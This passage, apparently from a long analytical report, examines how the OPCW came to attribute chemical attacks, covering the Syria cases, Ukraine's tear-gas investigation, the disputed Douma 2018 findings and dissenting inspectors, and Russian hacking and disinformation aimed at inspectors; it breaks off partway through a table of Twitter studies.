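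Supporters of attribution relied on Article VIII of the Convention, which allows members to decide any matter within the treaty's scope and to review compliance. They could also cite the existing rule that inspectors must report anything that might reveal a weapon's origin. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) builds on this rule. It directs the staff to identify perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons, which makes attribution look like an extension of work the treaty already required.

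The supporters had the better argument. An OPCW report imposes no penalty, so it is hard to see how it usurps the Council's power to coerce, and UN experts had named Iraq in 1986 without the Council's authorisation. Russia had a stronger case about consent. A government that joined in the 1990s could fairly say that it had accepted inspectors who report impurities in a sample, but had never agreed to a team that names culprits. But insisting on an amendment to the Convention would have given Russia back the veto it had in the Security Council, because a single negative vote can defeat an amendment. Syria could also have blocked one alone, and the Russian Embassy in Sri Lanka described any attempt to pass such an amendment as futile.

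The states that lost the vote then opposed funding for the new attribution work. In October 2018 the budget that included it received 27 votes in the OPCW's Executive Council, one short of the 28 it needed. The full membership passed the budget the following month by 99 to 27.

### The Identification Team's cases

Syria refused to recognise or deal with the Investigation and Identification Team, as the OPCW's head told the Security Council (Arias (2023), in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*). By December 2026 the team had published five reports, all based on the standard of reasonable grounds to believe.

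| Report | Attack | Weapon | Whom the team blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 24, 2017 | Sarin bomb | Syrian air force jet |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah hospital, March 25, 2017 | Chlorine cylinder; at least 30 people affected | Syrian air force helicopter |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 30, 2017 | Sarin bomb; at least 60 affected | Syrian air force jet |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 4, 2018 | Chlorine cylinder; 12 affected | Syrian air force helicopter |
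| January 2023 | Douma, April 7, 2018 | Chlorine cylinders; 43 killed | Syrian air force helicopter |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 1, 2015 | Mustard gas; 11 named people affected | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 1, 2016 | Chlorine cylinder; 35 named people injured | Syrian air force helicopter |

The team and the JIM together have blamed Syrian government forces for ten attacks and Islamic State for three, a small share of the total. By 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission had looked into more than 80 reported attacks, and independent analysts had counted as many as 336, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Confirms Chlorine Use. It's Time to Assign Blame*. The work is also slow; the people of Kafr Zeita waited more than nine years for a finding.

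The first report led to a penalty. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities where it had made them. According to HSToday, an American security news site, the Council reasoned that if Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah, it could not have declared and destroyed them all. Syria did not comply, and dismissed the team's second report as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. On April 21, 2021, the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote in the OPCW, sit on its Executive Council or hold office, which they had never done to any state. The punishment was mild for gassing civilians, but Russia could not veto it.

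Access improved quickly after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. On February 8, 2025, the OPCW's head met Syria's new president in Damascus, accompanied by the first member of the Identification Team to enter the country, according to the OPCW (2026). Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026) reported that Syria first cooperated with the team in the Kafr Zeita investigation. In May 2026, OPCW inspectors working with the new authorities announced that they had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)).

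Those munitions support the Executive Council's 2020 inference that Syria had not declared everything. They are weaker evidence about who carried out any particular attack. The SNHR, a Syrian human-rights monitoring group, argues that some of the bombs match the types used in documented attacks, which would at least show that the government still had the means.

### Ukraine: tear gas without a culprit

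The Identification Team has no mandate in Ukraine, where each side accuses the other of chemical attacks. Most of Ukraine's accusations concern CS, a tear gas. The Convention allows police to use it on crowds but bans it as a method of warfare, so finding CS in a sample does not by itself prove a violation.

Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical help, and the organisation published the results of three visits by its experts. In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found CS in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) reported CS in every grenade collected from dugouts at a Ukrainian observation post and from a nearby resting position. In its third report, that June, the OPCW added that it had found very low levels of CS on the remains of a drone.

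None of the reports identified who had used the chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, OPCW staff said their mandate was "never to look at where the grenades came from", only to determine whether they had been found along the front line.

Ukraine then used a little-noticed part of the 2018 decision, which lets a state investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory ask the OPCW for experts to help identify the perpetrators. Ukraine was the first to do so, the Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026) reported. On November 17, 2026, the OPCW published Ukraine's 79-page report. The investigators concluded that on September 20, 2024, a Russian drone dropped a Russian-made CS grenade on a border-guard post near the village of Illinka. The OPCW's staff found Ukraine's methods for collecting samples, examining digital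 evidence and keeping custody records consistent with their own standards, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks* (2026).

Two days later, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that he ordered attacks in which troops dropped at least seven such grenades between September 2024 and January 2025.

This is stronger than an accusation that outsiders cannot check, but weaker than an attribution by the OPCW. The organisation vouched for how Ukraine handled the evidence, but Ukraine, which is at war with the accused, drew the conclusion. The finding also covers only one grenade. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which left troops needing medical attention, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026).

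The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows the grenade falling. Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, claimed that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. Even if he were right about the post, he would still have to explain the grenade and the CS in the samples. The Russian outlet Vesti (2026) reported that in September he had questioned the honesty of the OPCW's experts and said that its staff had still not named a culprit, although Russia had voted in 2018 against letting them name one in Syria.

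Russia makes accusations of its own. According to Vesti, it told the Executive Council in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, on January 6 and April 17. The United States had accused Russia of using the same chemical in 2024. Izvestia (2026) reported in November that Russia expects a visit from OPCW experts in 2027.

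Ukraine's supporters have so far asked for accountability without giving the OPCW a new power to investigate. Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session* reports that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain launched an initiative, backed by Ukraine, to hold Russia responsible for repeated violations. On November 25, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using tear gas in combat. In 2018 the OPCW's members affirmed that investigators should identify the perpetrators of every chemical attack on a member's territory, but they ordered the staff to do so only in Syria. Another two-thirds vote could extend that order to Ukraine.

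## Douma, 2018: two investigations and an internal dispute

In 2018, 43 people died in an apartment building in Douma, a rebel-held city near Damascus. Less than three months later, the OPCW's members voted to let it name attackers in Syria. The OPCW investigated the deaths twice. In 2019 its Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In 2023 its Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force. Between the two reports, leaked documents showed that two OPCW inspectors had disputed the evidence.

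### The attack and the missile strikes

By April 2018, after a five-year siege, Douma was the last part of eastern Ghouta still held by rebels. Russian officers were negotiating the surrender of Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that controlled the city, until the talks collapsed on April 6 and heavy bombing resumed. On the evening of April 7, residents reported gas. The next morning, Jaysh al-Islam agreed to surrender. People who knew about the negotiations later told the OPCW that the gas attack and the threat of more shelling had played a key part in that decision.

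Much of the evidence came from two yellow gas cylinders at two apartment buildings. One lay on a roof terrace with its nose in a hole in the concrete, and the dead were in the building below. The other lay on a bed in an empty top-floor flat that had a hole in the ceiling.

Western governments blamed the Syrian government. Russia said the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service, had staged the attack (The National, *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma*, 2019), and Syria agreed. In different versions of this account, the stagers had filmed people pretending to be patients, brought in bodies from elsewhere, carried the cylinders up the stairs, or poured out bleach to imitate chlorine. Both governments also argued that Syria had nothing to gain from a chemical attack, though the surrender the next morning weakens that argument.

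Early on April 14 the United States, Britain and France struck a research centre near Damascus and a military site near Homs. In a draft of its interim report that later appeared online, the OPCW (2020) recorded that an advance team had set out on April 12 and that the full team reached Damascus on April 15. The strikes therefore took place before inspectors had seen anything. The White House had said that a significant body of information pointed to chlorine and that some also pointed to the nerve agent sarin, but neither OPCW investigation found evidence of a nerve agent.

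The inspectors then waited in Damascus. UN security officers who went ahead of them on April 17 met a crowd at one site and gunfire at another. The inspectors reached the building with the roof cylinder on April 21, two weeks after the attack, and the bedroom on April 25. Sanders-Zakre notes in *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* that they saw signs of tampering. Photographs show that someone had turned the roof cylinder over, added pieces of cloth and removed most of the metal frame that had lain beside it. Government forces and their Russian allies controlled Douma for most of the time between the attack and the inspectors' visits.

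### What the Fact-Finding Mission found

Chlorine use is hard to prove because the gas reacts with its surroundings and disappears within hours. The mission's chemists looked for the compounds that form when chlorine reacts with wood, concrete or paint. Inspectors took 44 samples from the building with the roof cylinder and 20 from the other, and sent a selection to two laboratories. The results showed that objects at both places had been in contact with "reactive chlorine", a term that covers chlorine gas but also the active ingredient in household bleach.

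The mission interviewed 39 people, 13 in Damascus and 26 outside Syria. Syria objected that nobody could tell who the 26 were, and the OPCW (2019) replied that it was protecting its witnesses. The OPCW combined the statements in one published summary without showing which came from Damascus, so outsiders could not see whether the two groups' accounts differed.

No inspector examined the dead, which was the largest gap in the evidence. The OPCW told Syria in late April 2018 that it might want to exhume bodies. Syria replied with a list of conditions, and the mission eventually dropped the idea because so much time had passed. The mission had eleven blood plasma samples from survivors, but it had collected only four itself and received the others from witnesses.

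Late in 2018 the mission asked three experts from three countries, working separately, whether falling cylinders could have made the holes. They concluded that the damage was consistent with falling cylinders. They also thought that the bedroom cylinder could have broken through the roof, hit the floor at low speed and ended up on the bed.

On March 1, 2019, the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical contained reactive chlorine and was probably chlorine gas, and the mission considered it "possible" that it came from the cylinders. DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) noted that the mission assigned no blame.

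Russia called the attack staged, but in May 2019 it told the United Nations in writing that it did not contest the finding that the cylinders may have contained chlorine gas. In 2021 Syria referred to them as "two chlorine cylinders". The main question was therefore how the cylinders had got to where they were found.

### The dissenting inspectors

On May 13, 2019, a website run by academic critics of the investigation published the executive summary of an internal OPCW document called "Engineering Assessment of Two Cylinders". Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had helped the mission in Douma, wrote the document and dated it February 27, two days before the final report came out. He concluded that there was "a higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that they had fallen from aircraft.

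Henderson made two main arguments. He calculated that the roof cylinder, falling from at least 500 metres, would have gone straight through the concrete instead of sticking in it. He also could find no way for the damaged cylinder in the bedroom to have passed through the hole with its valve intact, or to have bounced from the floor onto the bed.

According to SABC News, OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias said the final report left out this assessment because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's mandate. This was a weak reason, because the mission had published its three experts' view that the damage matched falling cylinders. Only the government and its allies had aircraft over Douma, so that view pointed to the air force. If the mandate ruled out an analysis that pointed to rebels, it should have ruled out this one too.

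A second inspector, who spoke to journalists as "Alex", objected mainly to the editing of the interim report. WikiLeaks published one of his emails on November 23, 2019, and five more documents on December 14. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* points out that four of the six concern the interim report rather than the final one. In the June 2018 email, he complained that an edited draft overstated the evidence that the cylinders had released chlorine, described the levels of chlorinated compounds as high when some were only one or two parts per billion, and left out doubts about the victims' symptoms.

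He won part of this argument at the time. The OPCW's interim report of July 6, 2018, said only that laboratories had found various chlorinated chemicals and that the team was still working out what the results meant. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), the inspector confirmed in writing that he agreed with that version. His email is good evidence that managers tried to publish a stronger claim than the data then supported, but it can't show that the final report, published eight months later, was wrong.

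WikiLeaks later published minutes that were more troubling for the final report. They recorded that at a June 2018 meeting, toxicologists consulting for the OPCW saw no match between the victims' symptoms and chlorine. Chlorine smells strongly and stings the eyes and throat, so people usually have time to escape it. But videos from Douma showed people lying dead close together on the stairs and in the flats, with foam at their mouths. The mission acknowledged in its final report that it could not precisely link the symptoms to a specific chemical, but it did not mention the toxicologists' view.

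In January 2020 Henderson addressed an informal meeting of Security Council members by video. According to Russia's summary, circulated by the United Nations (2020), he said that by July 2018 there were "serious misgivings" within the team about whether a chemical attack had occurred. He also said that he was not a whistleblower, that he held the OPCW in the highest regard, and that science and engineering should settle the matter. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* reports that Bellingcat and other independent reviewers thought the leaks did not undermine the mission's conclusions.

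Some academic critics went further than the inspectors, arguing that the mission had asked its experts only about falling cylinders, not about people carrying them upstairs. They also suggested that the victims had died elsewhere, in a massacre the rebels had arranged, and that the fire in the room below the roof cylinder had started before any gas came out.

### The inquiry into the leaks

In July 2019 Arias opened an inquiry into breaches of confidentiality. The Arms Control Association called it independent and external, but Melono (2020) explained in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* that his own deputy led it. Two outside investigators assisted her. They interviewed 29 people, but neither inspector cooperated.

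The inquiry found that Henderson had enlisted university professors against his team leader's instructions and misled them into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them. He gave them a USB drive that he said contained only public material, but it also held documents classified at the OPCW's highest level of secrecy. He then showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The second inspector kept discussing secret details of the case with staff after he left in August 2018. The investigators did not have enough evidence to say that either man had sent the assessment to the website.

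These were serious breaches, because witnesses in a war zone will not talk to an organisation whose staff pass classified files to outsiders. But as *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) complained, the inquiry did not address the substance of the leaks. In April, the Permanent Mission of Syria to the OPCW sent questions about it in a *Note Verbal* (2020) and asked the organisation to publish the answers.

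The OPCW nevertheless used the inquiry to defend its finding. It said that Henderson was never a member of the mission, had played a "minor supporting role" and had not seen the later laboratory results, interviews and expert reports. The second inspector had not completed his field training, so he never left the command post in Damascus. He left the OPCW six months before the final report.

These facts help show how much evidence the two men had seen, but they cannot establish whether a cylinder fits through a hole. They also understate Henderson's experience with the cylinders. He was a former team leader who had helped take measurements at one of the sites and handle the cylinders. The mission had later assigned him to catalogue its information about them and work out what further studies would need.

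### Testing for a staged attack

The Identification Team worked on Douma from January 2021 to December 2022. It reviewed 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, and hired ten experts and specialists. Syria did not let the team visit. In 2018 Syria had told the OPCW that it was storing the cylinders in a secure place for its own investigation, but in July 2021 it reported that an air strike had destroyed them. The team had to rely on photographs, earlier measurements and the fragments that inspectors had brought back.

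#### Bleach or chlorine gas?

To test whether someone had poured out bleach, the team looked at phenols, compounds found in wood and concrete. Chlorine atoms attach to a phenol one at a time, and each makes the next harder to add. Bleach can add three, but the team's chemist knew of no documented case of it adding a fourth, which requires concentrated chlorine gas. Laboratories found the four-chlorine compound in concrete from the room under the roof cylinder, and in a pillow cover and wall paint from the bedroom.

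Some wood preservatives contain small amounts of the same compound, but always with larger amounts of a related compound with five chlorine atoms, which the laboratories did not find. The distribution of chlorinated phenols was also consistent with gas spreading from the roof cylinder. Samples from close to the cylinder contained heavily chlorinated phenols, a sample from across the street contained only lightly chlorinated ones, and a control sample from 20 metres away had no reportable amount.

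This largely answers the complaint that the traces were tiny, because the type of compound matters more than the amount. The team also had a better measure of exposure than parts per billion. One laboratory applied concentrated chlorine to wood the inspectors had collected. The amount of one chlorine marker rose about fivefold in samples the team classed as heavily exposed and about a hundredfold in lightly exposed ones, where much more of the wood's reactive material was still unused.

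The concrete with the four-chlorine compound is a weak point in the evidence because someone outside the OPCW collected it on April 8 and it did not reach a laboratory until July 24. The team says it reconstructed the chain of custody. The bedroom samples are stronger because inspectors took them themselves.

The team also argued that nobody could have faked the chemical signature in the wood, because scientists learned of it only through the Douma investigation. That is a good argument against staging with bleach, but someone who carried a full chlorine cylinder upstairs and opened it would have produced the same signature without knowing any chemistry. Syria had claimed that the bedroom cylinder was staged this way.

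If this version were true of the roof cylinder, the people who staged the scene would also have committed mass murder, because they would have released gas above a building full of people. The cylinder's valve had broken off, and a video from that night shows a white coating on the metal that was gone by the next day. The team identified the coating as frost, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly.

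#### Why so many people died so fast

A toxicologist who was new to the case reviewed anonymous accounts from 55 people and found them consistent with a sudden, very large dose of chlorine. Two sets of computer models suggested that victims had too little time to escape. In the models, people on the third floor could almost certainly no longer get out about 20 seconds after the cylinder burst. The same was true of the second floor after 60 seconds, and the gas reached lethal levels on every floor within three minutes.

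Residents had also learned to climb during gas attacks because chlorine is heavier than air, but this time the gas was coming from the roof. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* quotes Arias calling both the basement and the upper floors "lethal places to stay". Many people had been sheltering in the basement from the bombing, and the team thinks some of them died on the way up.

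This is a reasonable answer to the toxicologists of June 2018, who did not have the gas models. But the models assume that the cylinder emptied quickly into the building, so they show only that chlorine could have killed people this way. The team attributed twisted limbs and loss of bladder control to seizures from lack of oxygen. It also listed constricted pupils, which are more typical of nerve agents, without explaining how chlorine would cause them. It conceded that the symptoms alone could not prove chlorine exposure, and no one could reach a much firmer conclusion without autopsies.

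The team only partly answers the suggestion that the victims died elsewhere. It saw no wounds on the bodies, so ordinary bombing probably did not kill them. From the bodies' stiffness in the early hours of April 8, it estimated that the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. Neither point rules out that someone gassed them nearby on the afternoon of April 7. There is better evidence that they died in the building: survivors and rescuers described the gas there, samples showed chlorine there, and neither Syria nor Russia supplied any evidence that anyone had moved 43 bodies.

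The team only partly answered the objection about the fire. Soot on the cylinder and around the rim of the hole shows that both were there when the fire burned. Witnesses said people lit the fire after the gas was released, to clear the chemical from the room, but the soot cannot show whether the gas came out first.

#### Could the cylinders have fallen through the roofs?

The team examined Henderson's assessment in detail, and its reply about the roof cylinder is convincing. Henderson had shown that a cylinder dropped from 500 metres would go through the concrete, but he gave no reason for assuming that height. His result shows only that the cylinder, if it fell at all, fell from lower down.

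The height matters a great deal because, ignoring air resistance, a falling object's energy is proportional to the distance it falls. A cylinder dropped from 500 metres would land with nearly three times as much energy as one dropped from 175 metres. The team's simulations reproduced the crater with a cylinder hitting nose-down, at an angle of 45 degrees and about 55 metres per second, which corresponds to a drop of about 175 metres. If the cylinder hit a wall first and lost speed, it must have fallen from higher than that.

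The hole in the bedroom was 166 centimetres long. The cylinder and its metal frame originally measured about 167.5 centimetres, but the team estimated that the impact had shortened them to about 150, leaving room for the valve. The cylinder would have had to hit the roof almost flat, at 50 to 60 metres per second, then turn over, bounce off the floor and cross the room to the bed. The team's expert thought this conceivable, and the team noted that the bed was no less likely a landing place than anywhere else in the room.

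That refutes Henderson's claim that no set of circumstances could explain the scene. It doesn't make the bounce likely, and the bounce remains the most awkward part of the official account. But any alternative also has to explain the damage. Someone would have had to get two loaded cylinders and their frames, each set weighing nearly 300 kilograms, up several flights of stairs in two buildings during heavy bombing without anyone recording it, and find or make suitable holes. The steel bars in the concrete under the roof cylinder bent inwards, and the experts found no damage consistent with an explosive at either place.

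The team also tested whether someone might have pushed the cylinder off a taller building close to the bedroom. Testers dropped a replica from 16 metres onto a copy of the roof, and it did not break through.

### The helicopter, the base and the unit

After concluding that the cylinders fell from the air, the team asked which aircraft could have dropped them. The bedroom cylinder had landed with little sideways speed, which ruled out an aeroplane. It also had not broken the bedroom floor, so it must have fallen from less than about 1,000 metres. The best fit was a cylinder pushed tail-first out of an Mi-8 or Mi-17, transport helicopters whose rear doors crews could remove.

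Fourteen witnesses put the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Flight observers recorded five helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:23, and five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. The flight from Dumayr to Douma takes roughly 8 to 15 minutes. Of the seven bases within range, only Dumayr was active at that hour.

The Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit under Brigadier General Souheil al-Hassan, ran their operations from Dumayr and had the use of seven of the helicopters. The team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter under the unit's control had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people it could name: 17 women, 7 men and 19 children. It could not tell whether a second helicopter was involved.

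The team was more careful about who gave the order. At least two sources said al-Hassan had asked for chlorine munitions that evening, but the team could not corroborate this well enough to rely on it. Although Russian forces shared the base and flew the same type of helicopter, the team found no information that they had taken part.

Russia objected that Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 metres over towns, for fear of ground fire. In an earlier case, the team had suggested that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce the danger by day. The team replied that the Douma attack came after sunset, that the rebels' captured missile system no longer worked, and that pilots and analysts thought a lower flight feasible. A lower flight is plausible, but only flight records could confirm it, and neither Syria nor Russia provided any.

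The frames around the cylinders are separate evidence that the cylinders were dropped from an aircraft. They had fins, wheels and lifting lugs like those on chlorine cylinders from earlier attacks, including Saraqib two months before. Critics who reject the team's findings in those cases will give this resemblance less weight. But anyone staging the scene would have needed to copy the design or obtain two of the frames, and the wheels and fins make most sense on something that a crew rolls out of an aircraft.

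Taken together, the evidence makes a helicopter attack much more likely than staging.

### What witnesses have said since Assad fell

Syria and Russia had relied heavily on medical workers who said that nobody at Douma's hospital had suffered from chemical exposure. In April 2018 Russia brought some of these witnesses to The Hague. The Identification Team accepted part of their account, since its toxicologist thought that dust from the bombing could explain some of the milder cases in the emergency room. Dust would not explain the deaths in the apartment building.

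In early 2025, after Assad fell, two doctors and a nurse who had treated patients in Douma told the news agency AFP that his government had pressured them into giving false testimony to international investigators. They said officials had summoned them to a security headquarters in Damascus. Their accounts fit what the team had reported earlier, that there were reliable indications medical staff and rescuers had faced threats.

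Witnesses who change their story after a change of government may again be saying what is safe. But the new accounts agree with the chemical evidence, and the old ones came from people whom the accused government could arrest. The new accounts also make the mission's decision to combine witness statements in one summary look worse. If the mission had separated the statements taken in Damascus, readers could have judged how much it mattered where a witness was interviewed.

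### How the OPCW handled dissent

Arias said that the OPCW encouraged "serious and professional" internal debate. It could easily have shown this in March 2019 by following the UN's rule on dissents and attaching Henderson's calculations to the final report with a reply. Readers would have seen the 500-metre assumption and the answer to it together. Instead, a critics' website published a summary of his assessment ten weeks later, and readers had to wait until January 2023 for a detailed official reply.

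The OPCW made this worse by never publishing the three expert reports that the Fact-Finding Mission commissioned on the cylinders. Outsiders could read only the mission's summary of the expert work that contradicted Henderson, whereas the UN had published its measurements after Ghouta. The need to protect witnesses' names gives little reason to withhold a computer model of a steel cylinder hitting concrete.

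Governments opposed to the critics also missed chances to answer them. In October 2020, Russia invited José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, to brief the Security Council about Douma. Bustani, whom the OPCW's members had removed in 2002 under American pressure, supported the dissenting inspectors. Six Council members, including the United States, Britain and France, voted against hearing him, three voted in favour and six abstained. Russia's ambassador read out his statement anyway, and the vote allowed Russia to claim that the West had tried to silence him.

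The OPCW seems to have lost little support among its members over the dispute. They voted to suspend Syria's voting rights in April 2021, when the leaks were already well known. Fewer members voted against the suspension than had opposed the 2018 decision on naming attackers. However, more abstained in 2021, and that vote concerned the attacks at Ltamenah and Saraqib, on which no inspector had publicly dissented.

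## Hacking and disinformation aimed at inspectors

On April 13, 2018, while OPCW inspectors were on their way to Douma, Dutch agents caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the organisation's computer network in The Hague. Besides denying an inquiry's findings, governments that dislike it can spy on inspectors to learn what they know, discredit them with stolen or altered documents, frighten witnesses and staff, or put out so many rival accounts that the public gives up trying to work out which is true.

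### The operation in The Hague

That spring the OPCW was handling two cases in which Russia had a stake. Britain had accused Russia of the Salisbury poisoning and asked the OPCW to check its identification of the poison, a Soviet-developed nerve agent called Novichok. Four laboratories analysed the samples, and the organisation's report was dated April 12, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). The other case was Douma, where Russia's ally Syria was the suspect.

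The four men belonged to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), which carries the Dutch defence ministry's statement, describes how they entered the Netherlands on diplomatic passports, hired a car and parked it at a hotel next to the OPCW. The boot contained equipment for breaking into wireless networks, which was already switched on. The men left the equipment behind when the Dutch escorted them out of the country.

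The Dutch government said nothing publicly until October 4, when it exposed the men to make it harder for them to work abroad again. On the same day, the United States announced charges against the four men and three other GRU officers. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence*, the four had planned to travel on to Spiez in Switzerland, where an OPCW-accredited laboratory was analysing the Salisbury poison. Data from their equipment showed that it had connected to a Swiss hotel's network in September 2016, when someone hacked the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official staying there.

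Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the trip "routine" and noted that the Dutch had not protested in April, according to The Moscow Times. He said the men had been testing the Russian embassy's computer systems, VOA reported. This account doesn't explain why they were working from a car outside the OPCW, or why their equipment had been in the same hotel as an official who was hacked. The American charges are unlikely to go to trial because Russia does not extradite its citizens.

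The officers' aim is less certain. A senior British source told PoliticsHome that they were almost certainly trying to disrupt the Salisbury investigation, but that their full intent was hard to know because they had failed. They could hardly have hoped to change the Salisbury result on April 13, because the OPCW's report was dated April 12. But they might have found material to discredit it, or got an early look at the Douma inquiry.

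In May 2018, GRU hackers also sent OPCW employees emails disguised as messages from the Swiss authorities, according to the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*.

### Learning what inspectors know

A government that knows what inspectors have found can prepare its answers. In May 2025 the IAEA told its member states that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and studied the agency's confidential documents, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Grossi, the agency's director, said Iran had done this several years earlier. He was probably referring to the episode described in 2022 by The Wall Street Journal, which reported that Iranian officials had circulated secret agency records between 2004 and 2006 and used them to prepare cover stories.

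Iran's opponents have done similar things. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's phone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for grounds to remove him from the IAEA.

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, hackers copied WHO's internal email site to collect staff passwords, apparently without success, Reuters reported. In April WHO said that attacks on it had risen more than fivefold in a year, and that someone had put about 450 of its active email addresses and passwords online. The passwords were not recent, but the leak affected an older system used by staff, retired staff and partners. Some of the activity was ordinary crime, such as emails asking for donations to a fake fund, so the fivefold rise is poor evidence of how much governments were spying on WHO.

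### Stolen and altered material

On April 14, 2018, the day after the Dutch caught the four officers, Lavrov said Russia had received confidential information from the Spiez laboratory. According to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*, he said the Salisbury samples contained BZ, a chemical that NATO countries had once stocked and Russia had never developed.

Lavrov gave a real finding a false meaning. Two laboratories had reported an ingredient of BZ, but the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the Executive Council on April 18 that it came from a control sample the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared as a quality check, and that it had "nothing to do with" the samples from Salisbury. It isn't clear how Lavrov got the information. The officers in The Hague cannot have collected it on their planned visit to Spiez, because they never got there.

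Üzümcü's explanation was convincing, but outsiders could not easily check it because the OPCW does not share the laboratories' full reports even with its member states. It withholds them to protect the laboratories' identities, although Spiez's identity was already known.

The American indictment describes a clearer case of altering documents. After investigators exposed Russia's state doping programme, the GRU officers allegedly stole files from anti-doping organisations, altered some of them, and published private or medical information about some 250 athletes. They posed as activist hackers and contacted about 186 reporters. Mixing altered and genuine documents is awkward for the victim, because pointing out the alterations tends to confirm that the rest is real.

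### Pressure on witnesses and staff

On April 26, 2018, Russia brought 17 Syrians to The Hague to say that there had been no chemical attack in Douma. The OPCW had asked Russia to let its inspectors interview them first and to hold the event after the mission had finished. Russia's ambassador replied in *Statement by the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the OPCW* (Shulgin, 2018) that the inspectors had already interviewed six of the 17 and had chosen not to question the others. He also pointed out that the United States, Britain and France had not waited for the inspectors before bombing Syria. Those three countries and 14 others boycotted the event. Britain's ambassador said the OPCW was "not a theatre", 6abc reported.

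Russia's witnesses in The Hague talked about Douma's hospital, which nobody said had been attacked. According to The Intercept's *Russia Brings Syrians to The Hague to Make Underwhelming Case Chemical Attack* (2018), in nearly two hours none of them described what had happened in the apartment building where people died. Russian officials had promoted an 11-year-old boy as their star witness. In an interview filmed at a Syrian army facility, he had told Russian state television that he got sweets for taking part in a staged video. In The Hague he spoke for 40 seconds and did not mention the sweets.

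Such an event can damage an inquiry even if the witnesses are telling the truth. Someone who has testified in public beside officials of the government that controls his home town cannot easily tell inspectors something different later. Former colleagues of the hospital workers told The Guardian at the time that Syrian officials had threatened to harm the medics' families. The three medical workers who changed their accounts after Assad fell made a similar complaint.

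Inspectors and their managers come under pressure too. After the bombing of Iran in June 2025, the hardline Iranian newspaper Kayhan called for Grossi to be tried and executed as an Israeli spy. Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats against him, while Iran's ambassador to the United Nations denied that his government was making any.

### Flooding the public with rival accounts

King's College London's *Weaponising news* counted 138 separate and contradictory accounts of the Salisbury poisoning in 735 articles that the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik published in the four weeks after it. That number is hard to explain as the normal reporting of several theories about an unsolved crime. The tactic can work even if readers believe none of the accounts, because the accused government benefits if they conclude that nobody can know what happened.

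A Douma resident told the Associated Press that gas had killed his wife and two daughters, and he blamed the rebels. Iran's Press TV posted the footage. RT interviewed him on the same day and reported that he had called the chemical attack fake.

The White Helmets were the most frequent target. They filmed their rescue work with helmet cameras, so they produced much of the early evidence of attacks on civilians. Critics accused them of being terrorists, trafficking organs and staging chemical attacks.

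Several studies measured this campaign on Twitter. The data firm Graphika did the analysis for a 2017 report by The Syria Campaign, an advocacy group that defends the White Helmets. The group announced the report in *Russian trolls attack Syrian humanitarians to cover up war crimes*, and EA WorldView summarised its design. The group also commissioned ISD (2022), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank. University researchers produced the other studies. Wilson and Starbird (2020), in *Cross-Platform Disinformation Campaigns*, mapped who was retweeting whom. Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer (2020), in *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation*, looked for accounts that posted nearly identical text within ten seconds of each other.

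| Study | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| The Syria Campaign | 12.6 million tweets from almost 2.65 million accounts; 12,352 influential accounts mapped | More than 6,000 of the mapped accounts also appeared in another Russian disinformation campaign; hostile tweets reached an estimated 56 million people |
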